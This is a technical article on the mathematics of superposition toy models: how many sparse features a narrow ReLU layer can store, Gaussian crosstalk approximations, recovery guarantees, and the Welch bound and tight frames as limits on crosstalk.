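# Symmetric solutions of superposition models with very many features

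## Sparse features, compression and the limit of many features

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that is usually absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives as examples a floppy ear in a picture and a word that refers to Martin Luther King. A layer holds its information as a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space, and many features seem to correspond to directions in that space. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, so with more than m features some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others.

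Single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks hard to interpret. Superposition is one explanation, but it is difficult to study in a large network because nobody has a list of the features. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a small model with a known list. The model passes n features through a narrow layer of width m and has to reproduce them on the other side. It has no simple solution in general, but Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) found in *The Persian Rug* that it becomes tractable when the features are statistically identical and very numerous, because the loss then depends on the weights through only three numbers. Real features are not identical, so the value of that solution depends on how much of it still holds when features differ.

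### Three colours in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colour. A colour on a screen is a mixture of red, green and blue, each in an amount between 0 and 1. If only two numbers can be stored, red can point in the direction (1, 0), with green and blue 120 degrees to either side of it, at (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Every mixture is then a point in the plane.

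The three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't move the point. For example, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point, so no decoder can tell them apart. But if every mixture contains at most two of the colours, each point belongs to exactly one mixture, and all three amounts can be recovered from two numbers. In the cases of interest below, the typical number of active features is far smaller than m, and m is far smaller than n.

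### The model and its data

The input x has n entries, one per feature. An encoder matrix turns x into m numbers. A decoder matrix turns those back into n numbers, to which the network adds a bias b (one constant per feature) before applying the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so it is convenient to write that product as a single n-by-n matrix W:

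x̂ = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between x̂ and x, averaged over inputs. Below, "loss" means this error per feature. Elhage and colleagues used the transpose of the encoder as the decoder and could weight some features' errors more heavily than others'. Cowsik and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder as separate matrices and weighted all features' errors equally.

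The narrow layer limits the rank of W to at most m. Conversely, any n-by-n matrix of rank m or less is the product of a decoder and an encoder of the right sizes. Perfect reproduction would require W to be the identity matrix, which has rank n, so the network can only approximate the identity when m is smaller than n.

In the data, each of the n features is active with probability p, independently of the others, so pn features are active on average. A feature's value is uniform on [0, 1] when it is active and zero otherwise. It therefore has mean p/2 and mean square p/3, which gives a variance of p/3 − p²/4.

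Written out for feature i, the output is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)

The diagonal entry Wᵢᵢ is the gain on the feature's own value. The sum is crosstalk, the part of one feature's output that comes from other active features.

In the colour example, the ReLU removes some of the crosstalk. If only red is active, with value t, the three outputs before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. Crosstalk that pushes an absent feature below zero therefore causes no error. Positive crosstalk passes through the ReLU unless a negative bias brings the output below zero. The same bias also lowers the output of active features, and a larger gain only partly makes up for that.

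Two features and one dimension show how much sparsity helps. A model can store x₁ − x₂ and decode the first feature as its positive part and the second as its negative part. This is exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, and the expected squared error, summed over both features, is p²/3. If the model instead stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs the mean for the second, the expected squared error is the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. For p = 0.05 the two errors are about 0.0008 and 0.016. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a version of this example with on-off features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the same comparison, between an added error of order p² and a reduction of order p,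 to show that giving m features a dimension each and dropping the rest is never optimal when features are independent and rare.

### What a linear decoder achieves

Without the ReLU there is no such advantage. The output is then Wx + b, and the best bias simply corrects the averages. Because the features are independent with equal variance, the remaining error is that variance times the sum of the squared entries of W − I, where I is the identity. The identity has n eigenvalues equal to one. A matrix of rank m can match m of them and misses the other n − m, so with ρ = m/n for the width ratio,

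linear loss per feature = (1 − ρ) × variance of one feature

Widening the layer from 5 to 10 percent of the number of features lowers this loss only from 95 to 90 percent of the variance. Shi and colleagues state the bound for any linear encoder and linear decoder. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short argument for zero-mean features and a decoder that is the encoder's transpose. The total reduction in error is the variance times the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of W. Each term is at most one, and at most m terms are nonzero, so each dimension removes at most one feature's worth of variance.

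Quite different matrices reach this optimum. W can reproduce m features perfectly and ignore the others, or it can be a projection onto an m-dimensional subspace tilted equally towards all n features, in which case every output contains a fraction ρ of its own feature plus crosstalk. Overlap therefore doesn't lower the loss of a linear decoder. The best W also doesn't depend on p, which affects the loss only through the variance. Any improvement on the (1 − ρ) line must come from the nonlinearity acting on sparse data, and the losses of the trained ReLU networks of Cowsik and colleagues fall well below the line at small widths.

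### Symmetric data and asymmetric weights

The data rule above has permutation symmetry, meaning that relabelling the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Applying the same reordering to the rows and columns of W and the entries of b therefore leaves the loss unchanged. One might expect the best weights to treat all features alike too.

A symmetric function need not have symmetric minima. For example, (z² − 1)² is the same for z and −z, yet its minima are at 1 and −1, and the symmetric point z = 0 is a local maximum. Symmetry guarantees only that the mirror image of a minimum is also a minimum. In *Symmetry & Critical Points*, Arjevani (2024) proves a stronger result about critical points, which are the points where a function's slope is zero in every direction. If a symmetric critical point exists, those adjacent to it generically break the symmetry.

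Exact symmetry of the weights is of little use in the superposition model. If no relabelling of the features changes W, then W has one value on the diagonal and one value everywhere else. Such a matrix has rank at least n − 1 unless all its entries are equal, in which case a common bias makes every output the same. The colour triangle, with n = 3 and m = 2, just fits because its matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, has rank 2. When m is well below n, a useful W must treat some pairs of features differently from others.

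A weaker, statistical symmetry is still possible. The off-diagonal entries may all differ, but every row has the same diagonal entry and the same mean and spread among its off-diagonal entries. A solution with this symmetry gives every feature the same gain, bias and crosstalk variance.

Even the weaker symmetry can fail. When Guo and colleagues trained networks with a narrow layer on identical features, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors of almost zero length. Leaving some features out can raise the loss less than the crosstalk from keeping all of them. Permutation symmetry of the data is therefore a reason to look for a symmetric solution, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds one or that the true optimum is symmetric.

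### Many features, and many active features

The model becomes solvable in the limit where n and m both grow while p and ρ stay fixed. The mean number of active features, pn, then grows too. The crosstalk on each output becomes a sum of many contributions, and its distribution approaches a Gaussian if no small group of them dominates.

"High sparsity" also refers to a different limit, in which n can be arbitrarily large but p shrinks so that pn stays around one. Most inputs then have zero, one or two active features. Crosstalk on an output is typically a single entry of W times a single value, so there is nothing to average over. Elhage and colleagues did much of their mathematical analysis in this regime, keeping only the terms with at most one active feature.

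Results on sparse data in the many-feature limit assume that n becomes large before p becomes small, so pn, the average number of active features, is still large. Guo and colleagues state the condition as pn and m both being much greater than 1 and much less than n. In a typical experiment of theirs, an average of 50 out of 10,000 features are active. In one of the networks Cowsik and colleagues trained, with n = 512 and p = 0.045, the average is about 23.

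### Polygons and polytopes in small models

The earliest results came from models with few features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. On dense data, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the vectors in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their vectors forming a pentagon.

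They then turned to identical features, with n = 400 and m = 30, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. Their measure divides the squared length of a feature's vector by the summed squares of all the vectors' projections onto its direction, so a feature that shares with nobody scores one. The scores clustered at particular fractions:

| Arrangement | Fraction of a dimension per feature |
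|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes were arranged in mutually orthogonal blocks, with no crosstalk between blocks. The blocks could also give identical features unequal shares of the dimensions. For example, five features in three dimensions might form a triangular bipyramid, in which three features occupy 2/3 of a dimension each and two occupy 1/2 each, whereas an even split would give each feature 3/5.

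In models this small, each angle has a visible effect on the loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the extreme case of exactly one active feature per input and proved that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss. For six features, the total loss is 0.0687 for a pentagon with the sixth feature dropped and 0.0482 for a hexagon. The dropped feature accounts for 0.0556 of the pentagon's loss (it is active a sixth of the time, with mean square 1/3), which leaves 0.013 for the other five. Adding the sixth vector removes that 0.0556 but narrows the angle between neighbours from 72 to 60 degrees, which raises the rest of the loss from 0.013 to 0.048. The best arrangement also depends on how often each feature is active. In the five-feature model of Elhage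 and colleagues, the best solution switched from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with one feature left out, once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest.

Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry of these shapes was partly peculiar to their toy model. Shi and colleagues point out that a quadratic variant of the model favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU version forms small polytopes. But the polytopes still appeared with 400 features in 30 dimensions, so a large n is evidently not enough by itself to make the geometry irrelevant. To describe the loss in terms of a few averages, one has to specify how many features there must be, how many of them must be active at once, and how wide the layer must be before the angles between particular vectors stop mattering.

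## Theory: why the loss depends on only three numbers

The combined matrix W of a network with 512 features has 262,144 entries, and in principle the loss depends on all of them and on the 512 biases. Cowsik and colleagues replace them with three numbers: a gain, a bias and a crosstalk variance. First, the central limit theorem reduces each row of W to a few summary statistics. Symmetry then makes those statistics the same for every row. These two steps rest on different assumptions, so one can fail while the other holds.

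### From a matrix to three numbers per row

Write aᵢ for the gain Wᵢᵢ of feature i, and divide the crosstalk on its output by that gain:

νᵢ = (1/aᵢ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼxⱼ

The output then becomes

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ(xᵢ + νᵢ) + bᵢ)

Everything so far is exact. Dividing by the gain puts crosstalk in the same units as the feature, so νᵢ = 0.1 has the same effect on the output as raising the feature value by 0.1.

The loss is an average of squared errors, one per feature, and the error of feature i involves only xᵢ and νᵢ. The same active features produce the crosstalk on every output, so the crosstalk terms depend strongly on each other. This doesn't affect the loss, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent. The variables xᵢ and νᵢ are independent of each other, because νᵢ leaves out xᵢ and the features fire independently. So the loss depends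 on row i only through aᵢ, bᵢ and the probability distribution of νᵢ.

If that distribution is Gaussian, its mean and variance determine it completely. They follow from the mean p/2 and the variance p/3 − p²/4 of a single feature:

mean of νᵢ = (p/2) × (1/aᵢ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ

σᵢ² = (p/3 − p²/4) × (1/aᵢ²) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ²

The mean of νᵢ adds a constant to the input of the ReLU, just as bᵢ does, and only their total affects the output. From here on, b stands for that total and ν has mean zero. The rows of W can therefore have different sums without increasing the loss, as long as the biases make up for the differences.

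Each row now contributes an error that depends on three numbers, aᵢ, bᵢ and σᵢ, and the loss is the average of these errors over the rows. This reduces the problem from about n² numbers to 3n. If all rows have the same gain, the same total bias and the same sum of squared off-diagonal entries, the 3n numbers reduce to three.

### The loss written out

A feature is inactive with probability 1 − p and otherwise has a value u, uniform between 0 and 1. The loss per feature is therefore

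L = (1 − p) L_off + p L_on

With g(ν) for the Gaussian density with mean zero and variance σ², the two parts are

L_off = ∫ [ReLU(aν + b)]² g(ν) dν

L_on = ∫₀¹ ∫ [u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b)]² g(ν) dν du

where ν runs over all real numbers. L_off is the error from crosstalk that gets through the ReLU when the feature is absent, which happens only when ν exceeds −b/a. Its integral has a closed form:

L_off = (a²σ² + b²) Φ(b/aσ) + abσ φ(b/aσ)

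Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With no bias, L_off is a²σ²/2, since the ReLU removes the negative half of the crosstalk.

For example, in one network trained by Cowsik and colleagues, the gains are about 1.29 and the biases about −0.18. An inactive feature's output is then zero unless its crosstalk exceeds 0.14. An active feature with no crosstalk produces 1.29u − 0.18 (or zero if that is negative), which is too low when u is below 0.62 and too high when it is above. If σ is 0.1 and p is 0.045, L_off is about 0.0005, compared with 0.0083 without the bias, and L_on is about 0.018. The total loss is about 0.0013, or 9 percent of the error from always outputting the mean. Active features contribute more than 60 percent of the loss, although each is active less than 5 percent of the time.

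The gain doesn't need a numerical search. If b = aβ and a is positive, the output is a × R, where R = ReLU(x + ν + β). The loss is then quadratic in a, and its minimum is at

a = E[xR] / E[R²]

which is the slope of an ordinary regression of x on R. Training can choose a and b freely, but the width of the layer and the firing probability set a lower limit on σ.

### Why crosstalk acts as noise

The same input always produces the same crosstalk, but the formula for the loss treats the crosstalk ν as noise because each output receives only one number.

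Suppose x + ν is 0.3 at some output. The feature may be active with value 0.3 and no crosstalk, active with value 0.5 and crosstalk of −0.2, or inactive with crosstalk of 0.3. The other outputs carry information that would help tell these cases apart, but the ReLU at this output doesn't receive it. Any function in its place would also give the same answer in all three cases. Cowsik and colleagues take this as an example of a general principle that complicated deterministic correlations act like noise on a decoder with limited computing capacity.

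So σ measures what this type of decoder can't separate, which is more than the narrow layer has lost. A decoder that used all m numbers together could often work out exactly which features were active, and for that decoder much of the crosstalk would not be noise.

### When crosstalk is Gaussian

The simplest central limit theorem is about sums of identically distributed terms. The terms of νᵢ have different weights, so Cowsik and colleagues use a version due to Lyapunov. Let Yⱼ = Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − p/2) be the contribution of feature j, with its mean removed. The sum of the Yⱼ approaches a Gaussian if the following ratio goes to zero:

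Σⱼ E|Yⱼ|³ / (Σⱼ Var Yⱼ)^(3/2)

The ratio is large if a few terms supply most of the variance and small if many terms supply similar amounts. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probability at finite size that the standardised sum falls below any given value differs from the Gaussian probability by at most about 0.56 times the ratio.

For identical features, the ratio is the product of a factor that depends only on the weights and a factor that depends only on the data:

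Λᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|³ / (Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ²)^(3/2)

κ = E|x − p/2|³ / (Var x)^(3/2) ≈ 1.3/√p for small p

Cowsik and colleagues measure the largest Λᵢ in the network, which depends only on the weights. They find that it falls towards zero as n grows in their trained networks, and take this as evidence that no small set of entries dominates a row.

If a row has k off-diagonal entries of equal size and zeros elsewhere, Λᵢ is 1/√k. It is 1 in an antipodal pair, where each feature overlaps with one other, and 0.58 in a tetrahedron, where each feature overlaps equally with three others. These values stay the same however many mutually orthogonal blocks of such shapes a network contains. Λᵢ is small only if feature i overlaps with many others, which a large n doesn't ensure, so small polytopes can still matter with 400 features.

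If all the off-diagonal entries in a row are of comparable size, Λᵢ is about c/√n. The constant c is 1 if they have equal magnitudes and 1.6 if they follow a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying by κ gives

Lyapunov ratio ≈ 1.3c/√(pn)

The total number of features has dropped out, leaving only the mean number of active features. If p shrinks as n grows so that pn stays around one, Λᵢ still goes to zero but the full ratio doesn't. In the limit that Cowsik and colleagues study, p is fixed, so κ is constant and it's enough for Λᵢ to go to zero. But a small Λᵢ alone doesn't show that the crosstalk in a given sparse network is close to Gaussian.

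For their network with n = 512, p = 4.5 percent and about 23 active features, κ is 5.9. The values below are for two hypothetical rows of that size:

| Quantity | Entries of equal magnitude | Gaussian entries |
|---|---|---|
| Λᵢ, from the weights alone | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Full Lyapunov ratio | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Excess kurtosis of the crosstalk | 0.07 | 0.21 |

With a ratio of 0.26, the Berry–Esseen theorem only guarantees that the probabilities are within about 0.15 of the Gaussian ones. The real error is probably smaller, because the bound does not account for the signs of the entries. If positive and negative entries balance, the crosstalk is symmetric to leading order, and the main remaining departure from a Gaussian is its excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and is zero for a Gaussian. Values of 0.07 to 0.21 are small, but L_off comes entirely from crosstalk above −b/a,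 so it is more sensitive to the tails than to the middle of the distribution.

This kurtosis arises partly because the number of active features varies. In the example, that number has a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 4.7, so the variance of the crosstalk differs by about a fifth from one input to another. Guo and colleagues account for this by treating crosstalk as Gaussian for each number of active features, with a variance proportional to that number, and then averaging the loss over the distribution of the number. To lowest order, the variation raises the loss in proportion to the variance of the number of active features divided by the square of its mean. For independent features, this ratio is about 1/(pn), which approaches zero as the mean number of active features grows. If features tend to fire together, the number varies more, and the correction may not vanish.

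Guo and colleagues also describe an error in the other direction, in which the Gaussian approximation misses the fine structure of trained vectors and overestimates how much crosstalk passes through the ReLU. In their networks with 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the loss was slightly lower than the Gaussian formula predicted once every feature had a vector. They attribute the gap to finite size and find that it disappears when the number of active features is large and n is much larger still.

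### What happens when an assumption fails

The reduction to three numbers assumes that every row has the same gain, crosstalk variance and total bias, and that no row is dominated by a few entries. It also assumes that features are independent and that many are active at once. The result depends more on some of these assumptions than on others.

When the gains or crosstalk variances differ between rows, the loss is still an average over rows of the same three-number error. For example, Guo and colleagues found that identical features split into two groups, one represented and one not. They describe the represented features with one gain, bias and crosstalk variance, give the others a gain of zero, and average the two errors, weighted by group size.

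The same applies when features have different firing probabilities, with pᵢ replacing p for row i. The crosstalk variance for that row is the sum of Wᵢⱼ² Var(xⱼ), divided by aᵢ². The formula's result can now differ between features, but it still doesn't require the individual entries of W.

A dominating entry is a more serious problem. If feature i overlaps strongly with one other feature, its crosstalk is usually near zero and occasionally large, and a Gaussian with the same variance describes neither case. Correlation between features can also make xᵢ and νᵢ dependent, while the separation of L_on and L_off assumes they are independent. For instance, if two features never fire together, neither adds crosstalk to the other's output while the other is active, but the σ² in L_on still includes their overlap.

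### Proofs about which features are active

The argument so far is about a limit and takes the statistics of the weights as given. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result for finite networks without assuming equal rows. Their decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so each feature has a single vector wᵢ, and Wᵢⱼ is the inner product of wᵢ and wⱼ. The set of vectors is called a dictionary. Features are either 0 or 1, and the aim is for each output to be positive exactly when its feature is active. This aim would be unreasonable for values spread over [0, 1], since an active feature could be arbitrarily close to zero.

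Their Theorem 1 uses three properties of the dictionary: the smallest squared length α of any vector, the largest eigenvalue λ of W, and the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different vectors. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and the bias is

bᵢ = −½‖wᵢ‖² − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ

The outputs are then positive for exactly the active features, with probability at least 1 − ε, if

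p ≤ (1/λ) × [α/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

The proof is short. With this bias, the number that enters the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖²(xᵢ − ½) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − p)

The first term of the bias puts the threshold halfway between the values for an inactive and an active feature, and the second removes the mean of the crosstalk. The output has the right sign if the remaining crosstalk is smaller than ½‖wᵢ‖² in absolute value. The crosstalk is a sum of bounded, independent terms, so Bernstein's inequality limits the probability that it differs from its mean by more than this. Summing the failure probabilities of all n outputs gives the condition.

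If the vectors have length 1 and form a tight frame, meaning that they are spread evenly over all directions, λ is n/m. The condition becomes

pn ≤ m × [1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

If the coherence is also well below 1/log n, the network can identify on the order of m/log n active features. A dictionary that is only nearly tight has a slightly larger λ, which lowers this limit correspondingly.

Treating the crosstalk as Gaussian gives the same first term. For on–off features and a tight frame with m much smaller than n, the crosstalk variance is about pn/m. The largest of n Gaussian deviations is about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and requiring it to stay below ½ gives pn < m/(8 log n). The logarithm appears because all n outputs must be right at the same time. A low average squared error doesn't require this, since a few bad outputs among many hardly change the average.

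The theorem's constants are so large that it gives no guarantee for a network of the size in the earlier example. With n = 512 and a failure probability of 10 percent, the bracket is at most 1/74 even if the coherence is zero. For 23 active features, the theorem would require about 1,700 dimensions, more than the number of features. With a million features, 10,000 dimensions, a coherence of 0.01 (about the smallest possible) and a failure probability of 1 percent, the theorem allows 49 active features on average.

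A second part of the theorem is about the values of the outputs. For unit vectors, doubling the outputs brings every one of them within δ of its true value if the bracket in the condition is replaced with

δ²/(8 log(2n/ε)) − δμ/6

For δ = 0.1, the first term is a hundred times smaller than before. Bringing all n values within 10 percent takes far more width than identifying which features are active.

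### Guarantees for every input

Theorem 1 allows a small fraction of inputs to fail. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also ask for the largest k for which the decoder works on every input with at most k active features. For a given dictionary, this k is easy to compute. Feature i needs a threshold high enough that k other features can't push it over when it is inactive, and low enough that k − 1 others can't pull it under when it is active. Such a threshold exists if the k largest positive inner products with wᵢ, plus the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones, add up to less than ‖wᵢ‖².

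For a dictionary of independent Gaussian entries, they work with a simpler number k′, which is between one and about two times the true k. If n ≥ m ≥ 100, then with probability at least 90 percent k′ lies, up to rounding, between

½√(m/log(40n²)) and (3/2)√(5m)

The guaranteed number of active features is therefore of order √(m/log n). Equiangular tight frames do somewhat better. These are tight frames of unit vectors in which all pairs have the same absolute inner product, and the colour triangle is a small example. For n > m + 1, their exact limit is ½√(m(n − 1)/(n − m)), up to rounding, which is about √m/2 when m is much smaller than n.

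The square root appears because the worst input activates features whose crosstalk on some output all has the same sign. If each feature contributes about 1/√m, k of them add up to k/√m. With random signs, their contributions typically add up to only √(k/m).

For large m, m/log n is much greater than √m, but at moderate sizes the constants offset the difference. Equiangular tight frames exist only for special sizes, but one with about a million vectors in 10,000 dimensions would handle every input with up to about 50 active features, as many as Theorem 1 allows on average. With 100 million vectors in a million dimensions, the limit would be about 500 active features for handling every input and about 5,100 for handling nearly all inputs.

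Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. The set of k active features is fixed, and the dictionary is random. The values of the features can be anything between −1 and 1, as long as they don't depend on the dictionary. If there is no other noise, crosstalk stays below δ on all n features with probability at least 1 − ε when

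m ≥ (2k/δ²) log(2n/ε)

For δ = ½ this is 8k log(2n/ε), which agrees with the first term in the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues. A guarantee for every input would again need a width that grows with k² rather than k.

Vompa also checked the Gaussian approximation numerically. The tests covered 2 to 24 active features in dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 vectors, with 64 to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials for each setting. The Gaussian estimate of the failure rate approached the measured rate as failures became rare. Dictionaries built from random signs, Gaussian entries and Laplace-distributed entries gave similar results.

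The approximation works with so few active features in these tests because the number of active features was fixed and they all had the value 1. Crosstalk was then a sum of inner products between random vectors, and each inner product is already close to Gaussian. In the superposition model, the number and values of the active features also vary, and it takes many active features to average out this variation.

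### Why different matrices can perform alike

If the loss depends on only three numbers, then matrices that look quite different should give the same loss whenever those numbers agree. Researchers in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from a few linear measurements, have long known of a similar effect called universality.

The standard decoder in that field picks the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values among those consistent with the m measurements. As the number of active entries increases, this method goes from almost always exact to almost always wrong within a narrow range. In extensive experiments, Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, found this change in the same place for many kinds of random matrix as for Gaussian ones. They compared this to the central limit theorem,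 which also gives one result for many distributions and whose exact conditions took two centuries to find. The result does not hold for every matrix, since a matrix of all ones, for example, makes every measurement the same.

*Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) gives a proof for a large class of random matrices. In *Deterministic matrices matching the compressed sensing phase transitions of Gaussian random matrices*, Monajemi, Jafarpour and colleagues found the same behaviour in deterministic matrices, including several families of equiangular tight frames.

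These results don't transfer directly to the superposition model, because they are about exact recovery by a search that uses all m measurements together. The ReLU decoder treats each output separately and nearly always makes some error, so two matrices with the same recovery threshold could still give it different losses.

A theorem by Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022), in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, comes much closer. They study an algorithm that improves its estimate of a sparse vector step by step. Without measurement noise, the first step multiplies the true vector by XᵀX, where X is the measurement matrix, and applies the same shrinkage function to every entry. This is the superposition model with X as the encoder, Xᵀ as the decoder and XᵀX as the combined matrix. A ReLU with a negative bias is the shrinkage function for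 a penalty that is linear on positive values and infinite on negative ones. Dudeja and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the mean squared error after any fixed number of steps is the same for all matrices in a class.

Membership in the class depends on the eigenvalues of XᵀX, the size of the entries of its powers, and a random sign for each column of X. For a suitably scaled tight frame, XᵀX is a projection, so it equals its own square and all its powers are the same matrix. The conditions on the entries then reduce to equal gains (every diagonal entry is m/n) and no dominating entries (no off-diagonal entry is much larger than 1/√n). Equal crosstalk variance follows because the squared entries in each row of a projection add up to that row's diagonal entry. The random signs prevent the crosstalk in a row from adding up systematically, which could otherwise happen because all features have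 a positive mean.

The class includes random projections, equiangular tight frames with random signs, and randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix with random signs. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of ones and minus ones whose rows are mutually orthogonal. Cowsik and colleagues used one to build their patterned weights. The random choice of rows matters because some choices give off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal.

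Dudeja and colleagues illustrate the theorem with vectors of about two million entries, 10 percent of them active, and added noise. One of their matrices is an identity matrix next to a cosine transform, so each column is exactly orthogonal to about half of the others. This matrix gave the same error as a random projection at every step of the algorithm.

Even so, not all random matrices are equivalent. *Universality of Linearized Message Passing for Phase Retrieval with Structured Sensing Matrices* (2020) notes that, with noise or nonlinear measurements, Hadamard-type matrices behave like random orthogonal matrices and not like Gaussian ones. The same difference affects the ReLU decoder. The crosstalk variance σ² is proportional to n/m for an encoder with independent Gaussian entries and to n/m − 1 for a tight frame. When m = n/20, these factors are 20 and 19, which are nearly equal. When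 m = n/2, they are 2 and 1, so the Gaussian encoder has twice the variance.

The theorem also assumes that p stays fixed as n grows, so it doesn't cover inputs with only a few active features. It doesn't determine which matrix training will find. A network that drops some features has unequal diagonal entries, and one that arranges features in small polytopes has large off-diagonal entries, so neither is in the class.

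## Theory: the least crosstalk a given width allows

Training can set two of the three numbers, a and b, freely. Each output has its own bias, so b can take any value. Multiplying W by a constant changes the gain a but not σ², because σ² measures crosstalk relative to the gain. Lowering σ² requires shrinking the off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal, but they can't all reach zero when m is less than n, because the rank of W is limited.

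Cowsik and colleagues argue that the loss rises with σ², since more noise makes a feature's value harder to recover. We can confirm this by writing Gaussian crosstalk with a large variance as the sum of Gaussian crosstalk with a smaller variance and an independent Gaussian number ξ. Adding ξ to x + ν has the same effect on the output as adding aξ to the bias. The loss at the larger variance is therefore an average, over different biases, of losses at the smaller variance, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. So if a and b are always at their best values, less crosstalk never increases the loss.

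### The bound

If every feature has a nonzero gain, we can divide each row of W by its gain. This makes every diagonal entry 1 and keeps the rank at most m. The diagonal entries then sum to n, so the eigenvalues also sum to n, and at most m of them are nonzero.

In a symmetric matrix, the squared entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. In any other matrix, their total is at least as large as that of the squared absolute values of the eigenvalues. To show this, Cowsik and colleagues write W as QUQ†, where Q is unitary and U is upper triangular with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Multiplying by Q and Q† doesn't change the sum of squares, and the entries of U above the diagonal can only add to it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of m numbers that add up to n have a sum of at least n²/m, so

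Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² ≥ n²/m

The diagonal accounts for n of this total. The off-diagonal entries account for at least n²/m − n, which is n/m − 1 per row on average. The crosstalk variance of a row is its sum of squared off-diagonal entries times the variance of one feature, p/3 − p²/4, or (4p − 3p²)/12. Therefore

average of σᵢ² ≥ ((4p − 3p²)/12) × (n/m − 1)

When features are rare and the layer is narrow, the right-hand side is about pn/(3m), a third of the mean number of active features per dimension. The smallest possible values of σ for some typical cases are:

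| Features per dimension (n/m) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Active features have values between 0 and 1, so crosstalk of 0.5 or more swamps most of them. In the earlier example with 512 features and p = 0.045, σ was 0.1, which requires at least 303 dimensions.

The bound is on the average over rows, so some features can have less crosstalk if others have more. If a network drops some features altogether, the bound applies to the remaining ones, with their number in place of n. Dropping features can therefore reduce the crosstalk on the others.

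### Welch's bound and tight frames

Cowsik and colleagues note that their bound is very similar to one that Welch published in 1974. As Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, explain, Welch was interested in sets of signals that interfere little with each other when they share a communication system. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n greater than m, Welch showed that the largest absolute inner product between two of them is at least

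√((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

Welch derived this from a more basic result, that the squares of all n² inner products add up to at least n²/m. That result is the bound above when the decoder is the encoder's transpose and the vectors have length 1. Cowsik and colleagues extend it to a separate decoder, for which W need not be symmetric.

The extra freedom doesn't lower the minimum. The sum of squares equals n²/m only if W, after division by the gains, is symmetric and has m nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to n/m. Such a matrix is n/m times a projection onto an m-dimensional subspace. It is also the matrix of inner products of n unit vectors z₁, …, zₙ for which

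Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ = (n/m) I

This is a unit-norm tight frame. Frame theory, which Duffin and Schaeffer began in 1952 with work on Fourier series, studies sets of vectors that can represent every point in a space but contain more vectors than a basis. In a tight frame, the squared projections of the vectors onto a direction add up to the same total for every direction. Because W is a multiple of a projection and has equal diagonal entries, every row of W has the same sum of squares, n/m. A solution that attains the bound on average therefore attains it for each feature separately.

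Welch's bound on the largest inner product is stricter. Datta and colleagues show that only equiangular tight frames attain it, and these exist only for special sizes. Unit-norm tight frames exist whenever n is at least m, and can be made by taking m suitable rows of a real Fourier matrix and rescaling the columns. The patterned weights of Cowsik and colleagues are another example.

The colour triangle of Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives a quick check. Its matrix W has three entries of 1 and six of −1/2, whose squares add up to 3 + 6/4 = 4.5. This equals n²/m for n = 3 and m = 2. In each row, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to 1/2, which is n/m − 1. The outer products of the three vectors add up to 3/2 times the identity.

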